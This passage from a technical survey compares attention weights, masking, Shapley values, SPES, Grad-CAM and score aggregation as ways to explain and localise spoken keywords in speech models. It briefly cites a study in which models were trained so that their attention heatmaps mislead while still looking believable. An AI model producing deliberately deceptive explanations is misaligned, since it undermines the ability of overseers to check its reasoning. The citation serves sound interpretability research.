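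Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the classifier changed its answer. Classifiers that weighted whole sentences changed their answer in only about 9 to 14% of documents, although a typical document had ten sentences or fewer. This is partly because several sentences can each be enough for the right answer. But when Serrano and Smith removed weights one after another until the answer changed, starting with the largest often took more removals than necessary. For every model with an encoder that mixes context, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as ranking by weight.

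Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them, so the alternative weights might be ones that no trained model would produce. They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible, but these models' weights could not differ as much from the originals as those found by direct search. They also used the weights of a trained LSTM in a much simpler network that processes each word separately. The simple network did better with these weights than with weights it had learned itself, and worst with equal weights on all words. The LSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words are useful.

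*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) accepts the objection about detached weights, but describes models trained so that even the weights they actually use are misleading. People found the resulting heatmaps believable.

The search for alternative weights is weaker evidence than it looks. In the worked example, if two time steps had the same value, moving weight from one to the other would not change the output. Each set of weights would correctly describe the calculation that used it. Context mixing makes such ties likely because it spreads the same information over many positions.

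When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the average correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Serrano and Smith found that classifiers changed their answers much sooner when the encoder used only a word's close neighbours, and sooner still without any encoder. Without an encoder, ranking words by attention generally worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. Much of the trouble with attention reported in 2019 therefore came from context mixing in recurrent encoders. The keyword network has a window of 0.6 seconds, which places it between a recurrent encoder and no context mixing.

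### Cross-attention in speech recognition

Modern speech-to-text models use attention in a more complicated way. An encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the decoder computes a query vector from its own state and weights the encoder's vectors by how well they match it. This is cross-attention. For output token $i$ and encoder position $t$, a single attention head computes

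$$\alpha_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{t'} / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $k_t$ is a transformed copy of $h_t$ and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each layer of the decoder has several heads with their own transformations, so there are dozens or hundreds of sets of weights for every token, and someone has to decide which of them to read.

Programs already use the cross-attention weights of speech-to-text models to estimate when each word was spoken. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested how well the weights reflect what the model relies on. They used speeches from the European Parliament to test a 125-million-parameter model that transcribes English and two larger models that transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between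 the attention weights and saliency maps made with SPES, which hides many random parts of the sound and records how the probabilities for each token change.

Single attention heads did poorly. In the English model, their correlations ranged from about zero to 0.52, and the heads in the first two of six layers were close to useless. Averaging the eight heads of the last layer gave 0.59, higher than any single head. Averaging all heads in all layers gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.63 across models, languages and tasks.

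To measure the effect of context mixing, Papi and colleagues made a second kind of saliency map by hiding the encoder's output vectors instead of parts of the sound. Cross-attention assigns its weights to these same vectors, so mixing inside the encoder can no longer cause a mismatch between the weights and the map. The correlations rose by 0.03 to 0.18, reaching 0.52 to 0.75, so context mixing explains only part of the mismatch. The rest is consistent with weights differing from contributions as in the worked example, though errors in the saliency maps must also account for some of it.

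Papi and colleagues summarise these results by saying that cross-attention captures about half of the input relevance and at best 52 to 75% of the relevance at the encoder's output. These percentages are correlations, so they don't measure the share of relevance that cross-attention explains. Shared variation is usually measured by the square of the correlation, which is 24 to 40% for the input and 27 to 57% for the encoder's output.

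A deletion test on the English model gave a similar result. Papi and colleagues blanked out the highest-scoring moments in steps of 5% and measured how quickly the transcript got worse, on a scale where 100 is best. Attention scored 41.2. The saliency maps scored 91.3 in full detail, but they can pick out single frequency bands, which attention weights cannot. A fairer comparison is the 52.9 they scored when reduced to one score per moment. The test also favours saliency maps because it hides parts of the input, as SPES does. Attention is much faster to compute, however. Transcribing the English test recordings and saving the weights took about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, while the saliency maps took about 27 hours.

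A masking method that takes less compute may be no better than attention. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) compared explanations for Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, in *Listening with Attention*. On their deletion measure, where lower is better, plain cross-attention scored 0.58, against 0.60 for hiding stretches of time, 0.68 for SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and 0.72 for LIME. The difference between attention and hiding stretches of time is well within the variation between runs. Attention also overlapped slightly better with the true times of the words.

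Ranjan and colleagues improved on plain attention by giving more influence to heads with concentrated weights. They measure how spread out a head's weights are by the entropy $H$, which is 0 when all the weight is on one of the $T$ positions and $\log T$ when the weight is equal everywhere. Each head's influence is

$$\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

with an adjustable constant $\tau$, so a head with equal weights everywhere counts for nothing. Their full method also combines the layers, and multiplies the weights by how sensitive the output is to them, which addresses the problem in the worked example directly. It scored 0.45 on the deletion measure, and 0.57 without the entropy weighting.

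### Adding up attention over whole seconds

The keyword network takes the single largest weight as its answer. This method can fail in large models that accept sound and video. Suppose one second of video occupies 300 positions with a weight of 0.001 each, and one word of the user's question has a weight of 0.05. The word has the largest single weight, but that second of video has a total weight of 0.3, six times as much.

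Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that answers questions about text, images, sound and video. For each word of an answer, the largest attention weight anywhere in the prompt fell on the text of the question about 98% of the time. When they searched only the video, the resulting ranking of seconds matched the moments that people had marked as evidence no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52. Adding up the weights within each second gave an AUROC of 0.60.

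OmniTrace, the method they built on this, averages the weights over all heads in the last third of the layers and adds them up over every position $i$ in a source unit $S$ and every token $t$ in the answer:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{t} \sum_{i \in S} a_t(i).$$

A unit is one second of sound or video, a passage of text, or an image. The score needs no extra run of the model.

To test the scores, Yan and colleagues replaced some of the input with silence, black frames or blank text and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell. They subtracted the effect of hiding the same number of random units. For sound, hiding the top-scoring 20% of each clip lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.077 more than random hiding did, equivalent to making each token about 7% less probable. Choosing the units by leave-one-out gave 0.100, so OmniTrace achieved 77% of the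 leave-one-out effect for sound, compared with 96% for video and 95% for documents with text and images. Leave-one-out needed 16 to 41 extra runs of the model per question.

The share for sound rose from about two thirds when Yan and colleagues hid the top 10% of the clip to almost 90% when they hid half. OmniTrace was evidently better at finding the right region than at picking the most important second. The comparison with marked evidence in video also shows this. OmniTrace had a better AUROC than leave-one-out, 0.64 against 0.55, but its top second was marked evidence in 23% of cases, compared with 21.5% for a random second. This is a concern for the keyword task, which grades exactly one point.

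Adding up weights also favours larger units. In the documents, an image occupied hundreds of positions and a passage of text a few dozen. The summed scores correlated with unit size at 0.51, while leave-one-out effects correlated with size at only 0.09. Dividing each score by the unit's size overcorrected, changing the correlation to −0.60. One-second units of sound avoid the problem, but scoring whole words would bring it back, because words differ in length.

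Yan and colleagues chose their settings on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, then applied the same settings to MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model from another family. OmniTrace still achieved 72% of the leave-one-out effect for sound, but only 23% for documents. The attention weights that mattered in MiniCPM-o 4.5 were mostly outside the last third of its layers.

### Choosing the heads

The many attention heads in a large model do different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives an example in which a language model answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head put its weight on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the distances that the answer mentions, while two others put theirs on parts of the article unrelated to the question. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful head's weights with the rest.

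One obvious way to find useful heads is to look for those that put the most attention on the right part of the input. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, compared this with a slightly different rule in three models that answer questions about sound. Each test recording contained six people speaking in turn, and the question asked what one of them was talking about. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that a head puts on speaker $j$ when the question is about speaker $i$. The head's mass and its selectivity are then

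$$\text{mass} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} A_{ii}, \qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{A_{ii}}{\sum_{j} A_{ij}}.$$

A head that always puts 0.1 on each of the six speakers has a mass of 0.1 and a selectivity of 0.17, the lowest expected from a head that ignores the question. A head that puts 0.04 on the right speaker and 0.01 on the other five together has a mass of 0.04 but a selectivity of 0.8. Sorting by mass ranks the first head higher, although its attention does not depend on the question.

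Das picked the top 100 heads by each rule and forced the heads in each set to attend to a chosen speaker. If the model uses these heads to follow speakers, it should describe that speaker. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Model | Heads in both top hundreds | Chosen speaker described, selectivity heads | Chosen speaker described, mass heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% |
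| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% |

The overlap between the two sets ranged from most of the heads to almost none, so a rule that works in one model may fail in another. The 1.7% for Ultravox is harder to interpret because the mass heads in that model were mostly in early layers, about 17 layers below the selectivity heads on average, and Das did not test random heads from the same early layers. The failure may be due to the heads' depth rather than the rule that selected them.

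Das also multiplied each weight by the length of the vector that the head adds to the model's internal state, a rough version of multiplying weight by value. This raised the figure from 1.7% to 20.3%, so large weights on small vectors were only a minor part of the problem.

Forcing the attention shows what a head can do, but not what it did in the unaltered model. In Ultravox, only about 17% of the chosen speaker's extra attention came from the other speakers. The rest came from the text of the prompt and from the attention sink, a position at the start of the input where many models put surplus attention.

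Instead of choosing heads by a rule, one can learn how much each head should count. The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, called AT2, gives every head $h$ in every layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a part $s$ of the input by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head puts on $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, AT2 hides random parts of many inputs and records how probable the original answer remains. It then adjusts the coefficients until the total score of the parts left visible predicts these probabilities as well as possible. The experiments used 2,000 training examples with 32 random maskings each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new input takes less time than a single run.

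AT2 did about as well on new inputs as methods that mask each new input dozens of times or more, even on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft language model for which plain averages of attention did poorly. Its coefficients also worked on tasks they weren't trained on. Yan and colleagues adapted the idea to sound and images, and their version raised OmniTrace from 23% to 96% of the leave-one-out effect for documents on MiniCPM-o 4.5.

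These successes show that attention weights contain a lot of information about the effects of masking, but the learned scores are no longer shares of attention. In the version for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, about half of the coefficients were negative, so more attention from those heads lowered a unit's score. The scores are best understood as fast predictions of masking results. When masking gives a misleading result, for example because a recording contains the same evidence twice, an accurate prediction of that result will also be misleading.

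### Why the figures differ

The figures of "half" of the input relevance and "77 to 96%" of the leave-one-out effect can both hold for the same attention weights because they measure different things. Papi and colleagues measured how well two complete sets of scores match, while Yan and colleagues measured only the effect of hiding the top-ranked units. Suppose that a recording lasts ten seconds, and that hiding the first second lowers the output by 1.0, hiding the next lowers it by 0.2, and hiding any other second does nothing. Attention puts 0.2 on each of the first two seconds, 0.15 on each of the next two and 0.05 on each of the remaining six. The correlation between attention and effect is 0.63, the top of the range in speech-to-text models. But the two seconds with the most attention are the only two that affect the output, so hiding the top 20% achieves 100% of the possible effect.

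Papi and colleagues also used a finer time scale, comparing scores for steps of 40 milliseconds. A weight that is one or two steps off lowers their correlation, but the same error usually disappears within a one-second unit. Papi and colleagues' reference was more demanding too, since they hid parts of the sound 20,000 times per recording, while leave-one-out hides each second once. The good result for plain attention on Whisper is consistent with these differences, because Ranjan and colleagues compared attention with weaker masking methods than SPES.

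The results on attention mass can also be reconciled, because Das used mass to choose heads, while Yan and colleagues used it to compare seconds of a recording. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the recording can rank high by mass, but it adds the same amount to every second, so it doesn't change their order. OmniTrace would also have left out most of the early heads that failed in Ultravox, because it used only the last third of the layers.

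The keyword network avoids some of these difficulties. It has one set of weights per keyword, so there are no heads to choose among, and its encoder cannot move information across the whole recording. But its location estimate still depends on a single peak in the weights, and the layer after pooling can still make a small weight affect the output more than a large one. Most of the tests above compare attention with the effects of masking, so they measure the faithfulness of attention, not whether it finds the keyword.

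## Masking parts of the input

Masking methods replace parts of a recording and measure how a detector's output changes. The resulting scores depend on how large the masked parts are, which parts are masked together, and what replaces them.

### Keeping or hiding one segment

Olaleye and colleagues divided each utterance into segments of 200 to 600 milliseconds, with an overlap of 30 milliseconds between consecutive segments. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the utterance, $\mathbf{m}_t$ a mask with ones in segment $t$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p_w$ the network's probability for keyword $w$. The masked-in and masked-out scores are

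$$\alpha^{\text{in}}_{w,t} = p_w(\mathbf{a} \odot \mathbf{m}_t), \qquad \alpha^{\text{out}}_{w,t} = 1 - p_w(\mathbf{a} \odot (1 - \mathbf{m}_t)),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Masked-in keeps one segment and pads the rest of the utterance with zeros, so the input has its original length. Masked-out replaces one segment with zeros and keeps the rest. Its score is highest for the segment whose absence leaves the lowest probability.

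Suppose someone says "a boy kicks a football" and the keyword is "football". The network gives the keyword a probability of 0.95 for the full recording and 0.05 for an input of zeros. The other values in this invented example are as follows.

| Segment | Masked-in score | Probability without the segment | Masked-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a boy" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "kicks a" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
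| "foot" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "ball" | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "football" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Both methods choose "football", but masked-in tests whether a segment is enough by itself, while masked-out tests whether it is necessary given the rest. "Foot" alone only gives a probability of 0.30, so it is not enough, but removing it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, so it is necessary. A segment can also be enough without being necessary, if the recording contains the same evidence twice.

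How much a model needs a sound depends on which other words would fit the remaining sounds. In *Quantifying Consonant Contributions to Word Intelligibility via Acoustic Masking*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) silenced one consonant at a time in isolated words and checked whether speech recognisers still got the word right. Silencing a consonant generally hurt recognition more if that consonant distinguishes many pairs of words, as the first sounds of "cat" and "bat" do. After correcting for how common each consonant is, the average correlation between the number of pairs it distinguishes and the harm from silencing it was between 0.29 and 0.72, depending on the dataset.

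The number of network runs depends on how many segment lengths one tries. With lengths of 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds, a three-second caption has about 50 segments, so masked-in and masked-out each take about 50 runs, whereas attention weights come from a single run.

### Masking many combinations

LIME hides several segments at once. It first divides the input into $n$ segments and makes many copies with random segments missing. A list $z$ describes each copy, with $z_i = 1$ if segment $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ if it is hidden. LIME then fits a linear model to the network's outputs $f(z)$ by minimising

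$$\sum_{k} \pi(z^{(k)}) \left[ f(z^{(k)}) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z^{(k)}_i \right]^2,$$

where the weight $\pi$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution for segment $i$. Some versions also add a penalty that favours simpler models.

The random choice of copies adds noise. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, applied LIME to a network that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts, each divided into ten segments. Repeated runs gave roughly the same three top segments only when each run used at least 50,000 random copies. But ten segments can be present or absent in only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so running each combination once would have taken less computation and removed this noise.

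As the number of segments grows, trying every combination soon becomes impossible. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a method for finding which parts of a text a language model used for a statement. In one example, the method scored 98 sentences from 32 random maskings. An ordinary linear fit cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, so the method uses LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and pushes most of them to zero. This works if only a few sentences affect the statement.

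*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out scores, but the two methods can give different scores. In the football example, hiding only "foot" lowers the probability by 0.45. When the other segments are hidden at random, the average effect of hiding "foot" is 0.36, because "foot" has little effect when "ball" is missing. A linear model gives each half a single number, so it cannot represent that they matter mostly as a pair.

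Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Here the players are segments and the payoff is the network's output. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ segments and $v(S)$ is the output when only the segments in $S$ are present, the value of segment $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

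The bracket is the gain from adding segment $i$ to the segments in $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$. When $S$ is empty, the gain is the masked-in score minus the output for an input of zeros. When $S$ contains every other segment, the gain is the drop in probability that the masked-out score measures. The Shapley value is the weighted average of the gains over these and all other choices of $S$.

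In the football example, suppose that "a boy" never changes the probability. Suppose also that the probability is 0.40 when only "kicks a" and "foot" are present, and 0.50 when only "kicks a" and "ball" are present. The Shapley values are then 0.11 for "kicks a", 0.36 for "foot" and 0.43 for "ball". They add up to 0.90, the difference in probability between the full recording and an input of zeros.

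Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ segments takes $2^n$ runs, or 32,768 for 15 segments. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) describes the usual approximation, which adds the segments in random orders and averages each segment's gains. For example, adding "foot", "kicks a" and "ball" in that order gives gains of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.55, which also add up to 0.90. In *TRACE* (2026), a study of models that answer yes-or-no questions about sounds, the procedure hides small windows of the recording one by one until all are masked, then adds them back. An order with $n$ windows therefore takes about $2n$ runs and measures each window twice.

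### SPES for speech-to-text models

*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for identifying which frequencies, as well as which moments, matter to a model that transcribes speech. The method masks parts of the spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each time and frequency.

SPES first groups neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, using a clustering algorithm made for images. A patch can therefore follow the shape of a sound, such as a frequency band in a vowel. SPES does this at three levels of detail to capture patterns of different sizes. The levels use 400, 500 and 600 patches per second, with a cap on the number of patches for long recordings. It then makes 20,000 masked copies, hiding each patch with a probability of one half.

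For every token, SPES compares the model's probabilities for all tokens in its vocabulary before masking, $P$, and after masking, $P'$. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical:

$$r = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P'(y)}.$$

The score of a cell $c$ is the average change over the copies in which it was hidden:

$$s_c = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,(1-M_{i,c})}{\sum_i (1-M_{i,c})},$$

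where $M_{i,c}$ is 0 if copy $i$ hides the cell and 1 otherwise. Since $r$ is never negative, a high score shows that the cell affects the prediction but not whether it makes the chosen token more or less likely.

SPES also masks the tokens the model has already produced, in 2,000 separate copies. This helps explain predictions that depend little on the sound. The heatmaps for "years" were scattered over the recording, and Fucci and colleagues think the model often predicted this word from a number just before it.

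The evaluation of SPES on English speech from the MuST-C corpus used the deletion test that Papi and colleagues later applied to attention weights. It also measured the size of the explanations, based on the share of cells that score above a range of thresholds.

| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Size (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking random single cells | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.0 | 36.9 |
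| SPES | 92.5 | 29.7 |
| SPES with a regular grid of patches | 90.7 | 33.3 |
| SPES with the fall in the token's own probability | 87.4 | 29.9 |

Bubble Noise, an older method, covers the spectrogram with white noise except in randomly placed ellipses. It used only 1,000 masked copies because it is slower, but SPES was still better when both used 1,000. But the deletion test favours SPES because it replaces cells with zeros, as SPES does. The comparison with random single cells is fairer, since both methods used zeros and 20,000 copies. It shows that most of the gain comes from hiding patches instead of single cells. Fitting the patches to the shape of the sound adds less than two points to the deletion score.

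### Which parts of speech sounds matter

In a later study, *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) used SPES to find out which features of speech sounds a transcription model relies on. They used TIMIT, a collection of read American English with the start and end of every speech sound marked. The part they used has 450 sentences, each read by seven people. They analysed the 2,191 recordings that the model transcribed without errors and kept the highest-scoring 3% of cells in each heatmap.

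For vowels, nearly every moment of the sound contained at least one of these cells. The cells also tended to lie on the formants, the frequency bands that the shape of the mouth amplifies. They included the first formant in 71% of men's vowels and 65% of women's, and the second in 74% and 72% respectively. They included the third in about 47% of vowels and the fourth in about 29%. People also identify vowels mainly by the first two formants.

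Hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh" received more attention than "f" and "th", whose energy is spread over many frequencies. The highest-scoring cells included the strongest frequency of "sh" in about three quarters of cases, but included the strongest frequency of "f" in only 20% of cases for men and 8% for women. In sounds such as "t" and "k", the release of air mattered more than the nearly silent closure before it.

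These results agree with what phoneticians know about human hearing, but part of the pattern may come from SPES itself. The spectrograms are normalised so that zero is the average energy of the recording. Replacing a loud band with zeros therefore changes the input a lot, while replacing a patch of average energy changes almost nothing. Repeating the analysis with a different replacement value would show how much this affects the results.

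### What replaces the hidden sound

Masking replaces part of the input with something else, because the network still has to receive a value there. Sarpong and Commey point out that Shapley values have no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as absent. One option is to use a fixed replacement, such as zeros. Another is to average the model's output over many replacements that fit the rest of the input. If "ocean" is masked in "a surfer rides a wave in the ocean", these replacements would often be "ocean" again. Because zeros never restore the word, the two options can give different Shapley values.

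A network can classify even a fixed replacement as a particular sound. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) completely replaced 1,100 recordings and ran classifiers that recognise 527 kinds of sound on the replacements. One classifier's top answer was "Silence" for zeros, usually "White noise" for random noise, and usually "Mains hum" when each frequency was held at its average strength throughout.

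They then replaced only parts of the recordings. If masking only removed evidence, the outputs should move along a straight line from those for the complete recording to those for the complete replacement. Instead, the part of the change perpendicular to this line was 41 to 77% as large as the whole change. This shows that partial masking does more than remove evidence, but it does not measure how wrong the resulting attributions are.

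Mishra and colleagues measured the effect on attributions directly. They made excerpts with singing in exactly three of ten segments and used the 656 in which the network correctly detected singing. They then checked whether LIME's three highest-scoring segments were the ones with singing. The last row of the table gives the results expected from random guessing.

| Replacement | All three correct | At least two correct |
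|---|---|---|
| Average value of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Random noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |
| Random guessing | 1% | 18% |

Masking with the lowest value, which is closest to silence, was clearly the worst. Masking with zero did better, probably because these spectrograms are normalised too, so zero is far from silence. But in a raw sound wave zero is silence, so two studies that both report masking with zeros may have used very different replacements.

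Mishra and colleagues propose testing several replacements on examples where the right answer is known and using the best one. The choice has to be made separately for each network. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a study of speech recognisers that also use video of the speaker, argues that masking with zeros makes comparisons between models fair because every model receives the same masking. But García-Peguinho and colleagues found that one classifier rated "Silence" the most likely label for an input of zeros, while another that differed only in its training rated "Music" most likely. The same replacement can therefore affect two models differently.

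Another remedy is to carry the mask through the layers of a convolutional network instead of replacing parts of the input. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested this with LIME on 512 images. In one set-up, accuracy after deleting the regions LIME ranked highest (lower is better) was 57% with black as the replacement, 35% with grey and 23% with the new method. The keyword networks are also convolutional, so the method could in principle work for them.

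### Segment size and cut sounds

Words are natural segments to mask, and Shen and colleagues found that word-aligned masking was much more consistent than masking very short slices for spoken commands. But finding exact word boundaries usually requires a transcript, and the keyword task is meant for languages without one, so Olaleye and colleagues used fixed windows of several lengths.

Fixed windows often cut words in half. If 600-millisecond windows overlap by only 30 milliseconds, a new one starts every 570 milliseconds, so a 400-millisecond word fits completely inside a window in only about 35% of positions. Starting a new window every 30 milliseconds would solve this, but for a three-second caption it would raise the number of runs at this window length from about 6 to 81.

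Segments can be too small as well as too large. When Fucci and colleagues tuned SPES on 130 recordings, the best setting used 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 patches per recording and scored 95.4 on deletion. Fewer, larger patches scored 92.9. More, smaller patches scored 94.2, probably because 20,000 masked copies then cover a smaller share of the possible combinations.

Cutting a sound out exactly at its boundaries doesn't remove it completely, because speakers begin to form the next sound before finishing the last. Yeo and colleagues therefore extended each silence by 25% of the length of the neighbouring sounds. They did not report results without this margin, so its effect is unknown. The margin also removes some of the neighbouring sounds. Even a short cut through a "t" can matter, because the release carries more information than the closure.

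*Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) describes a version of LIME that masks only segments near the sound it is meant to explain. Shen and colleagues report that this can make the explanations more accurate. But this version assumes that the evidence is nearby. For example, masking only the sounds around "ocean" cannot show that the network relied on a distant "surfer".

### Timing and familiar inputs

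Cutting a segment out and joining the ends would avoid having to choose a replacement. Many audio networks can't be tested this way because they only accept inputs of a fixed length. The keyword networks accept any length, but cutting would shorten the recording and join sounds that the speaker never said together.

Pastor and colleagues provide indirect evidence that timing matters. When they sped up spoken commands without removing any words, the probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 0.13 for the action, 0.07 for the object and 0.06 for the location. Cutting out a word does not speed up the others, so its effect could be smaller or larger. Padding with zeros, as Olaleye and colleagues did, preserves the original timing.

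Padding still produces inputs unlike ordinary speech. A common remedy is SpecAugment, which hides random blocks of time and frequency during training so that the network learns to handle gaps. Both SPES and the keyword experiments used networks trained this way. García-Peguinho and colleagues compared two otherwise identical classifiers, one trained with SpecAugment and one without. When the masked parts were replaced with zeros, SpecAugment reduced the variation in the perpendicular part of the output change from 14.6 to 7.5. It made little difference when the replacement was noise or average values, which the classifier had not seen in training.

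Masked-in probably leaves much larger gaps than the keyword networks saw in training. Keeping only 200 milliseconds of a three-second caption blanks 93% of the input, whereas masking out that segment blanks only 7%. Training on copies with most of the input hidden, as Hase and colleagues proposed for text, would better prepare a network for masked-in.

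## Four methods compared on spoken keywords

Olaleye and colleagues compared attention and masking with two other ways of locating a keyword, Grad-CAM and score aggregation. Both take their scores from the network's last convolutional layer.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method for image classifiers. For speech, the importance of feature $k$ to keyword $w$ is the gradient of the predicted probability, averaged over time. The score at each moment is the sum of the features there, each multiplied by its importance:

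$$\beta_{w,k} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{\partial \hat{y}_w}{\partial h_{1,k}} + \dots + \frac{\partial \hat{y}_w}{\partial h_{T,k}}\right), \qquad \alpha_{w,t} = \max\left(0,\; \sum_{k} \beta_{w,k}\, h_{t,k}\right).$$

Negative totals become zero because only evidence in favour of the keyword is of interest.

Suppose a network has two features, with importances of 0.5 and −0.2, and a recording has three time steps. The features have the values 1 and 0 at the first step, 2 and 3 at the second, and 0 and 1 at the third. Grad-CAM then gives the steps scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, so the first step ranks highest.

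The method needs only one run of the network and a partial backward run to compute the gradients. It worked fairly well on photographs. When Selvaraju and colleagues used it to draw boxes around objects, the label or the box was wrong for 56.5% of the pictures, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. The classifier mislabeled 30.4% of the pictures.

### Score aggregation

The speech researchers Palaz, Synnaeve and Collobert designed score aggregation for word-list labels. The last convolutional layer has exactly one feature per keyword, so $h_{t,w}$ is already a score for keyword $w$ at time $t$ and can serve directly as $\alpha_{w,t}$. The network combines these frame scores into one score for the whole recording, and a sigmoid turns the result into a probability:

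$$g_w = \frac{1}{r}\log\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\exp(r\,h_{t,w})\right], \qquad \hat{y}_w = \sigma(g_w).$$

As the positive constant $r$ approaches zero, $g_w$ approaches the average of the frame scores, and as $r$ grows, it approaches their maximum. For scores of 4, 0 and 0, the average is 1.33 and the maximum is 4, while $r = 1$ gives 2.94. A plain average would dilute a short word's scores in a long recording, and the maximum would let training adjust only one frame at a time.

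The frame scores must feed directly into the output, because with another layer in between, a score would no longer correspond to its keyword. This direct connection makes the scores easier to interpret than attention weights. A higher frame score always raises the probability, and a small change has the most effect at the frame with the highest score. But each frame score depends on about 0.6 seconds of sound.

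### Three ways to count a correct location

All three tests grade only the point with the highest score.

The oracle test, in which every recording contains the keyword, reports accuracy, the share of keywords located correctly.

For localisation after detection (the researchers' "actual localisation"), precision $P$ is the share of detections that are correct in both word and place. Recall $R$ compares the correct locations with the keywords that the network missed, and $F_1$ combines the two:

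$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Olaleye illustrates the difference with four recordings, three of which contain "man". The scores peak on the word in two of those three, so the oracle accuracy is 2/3. The network detects "man" in three of the four recordings, but only one detection is correct about both the word's presence and its location, so precision is 1/3. It misses the word in one recording, so recall is 1/2 and $F_1$ is 0.4. The recording in which it detected "man" but misplaced it lowers precision but does not count as a miss in recall.

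In the last test, the network ranks all test recordings by probability for each keyword, much like a search engine. Precision at ten is the share of the top ten recordings that contain the keyword and have their highest score on it.

### Results

The table gives the results in per cent. "Images" refers to training with labels derived from images, and "lists" to training with word-list labels. Attention, masked-in and masked-out all use the same network.

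| Method | Oracle accuracy, images | Oracle accuracy, lists | $F_1$ after detection, images | $F_1$ after detection, lists | Precision at ten, images | Precision at ten, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-in | 57.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 79.8 | 21.9 | 86.6 |
| Attention | 46.0 | 73.7 | 25.2 | 72.1 | 32.1 | 79.7 |
| Masked-out | 25.1 | 28.2 | 12.9 | 57.8 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Score aggregation | 13.7 | 61.5 | 7.4 | 68.1 | 8.2 | 62.2 |
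| Grad-CAM | 12.7 | 13.3 | 8.1 | 17.4 | 4.2 | 15.2 |

Masked-in is the best method on every test with word-list labels, but with image-derived labels it is best only when the keyword is known to be present. Attention's lead of 0.3 points after detection is too small to matter. In *YFACC*, Olaleye, Oneață and Kamper (2022) later trained a similar attention network on the same English recordings with three random seeds, and its precision after detection had a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

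Masked-in is less useful for search than its large lead on the oracle test suggests. With image-derived labels, 38.9% of the network's detections were correct about the word. When the method also had to locate the word, precision fell to 28.8% with attention and 28.3% with masked-in, so both methods located nearly three quarters of the correctly detected keywords. Most of masked-in's lead must therefore come from recordings in which the network did not detect the keyword, which a search would not normally return.

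Attention has a clear advantage among the top ten recordings. On average, 43.7% of them contained the keyword. Attention located it in about 73% of these, compared with about half for masked-in. One possible but untested reason is that the highest-ranked recordings tend to contain several related words, each of which gets a high masked-in score by itself.

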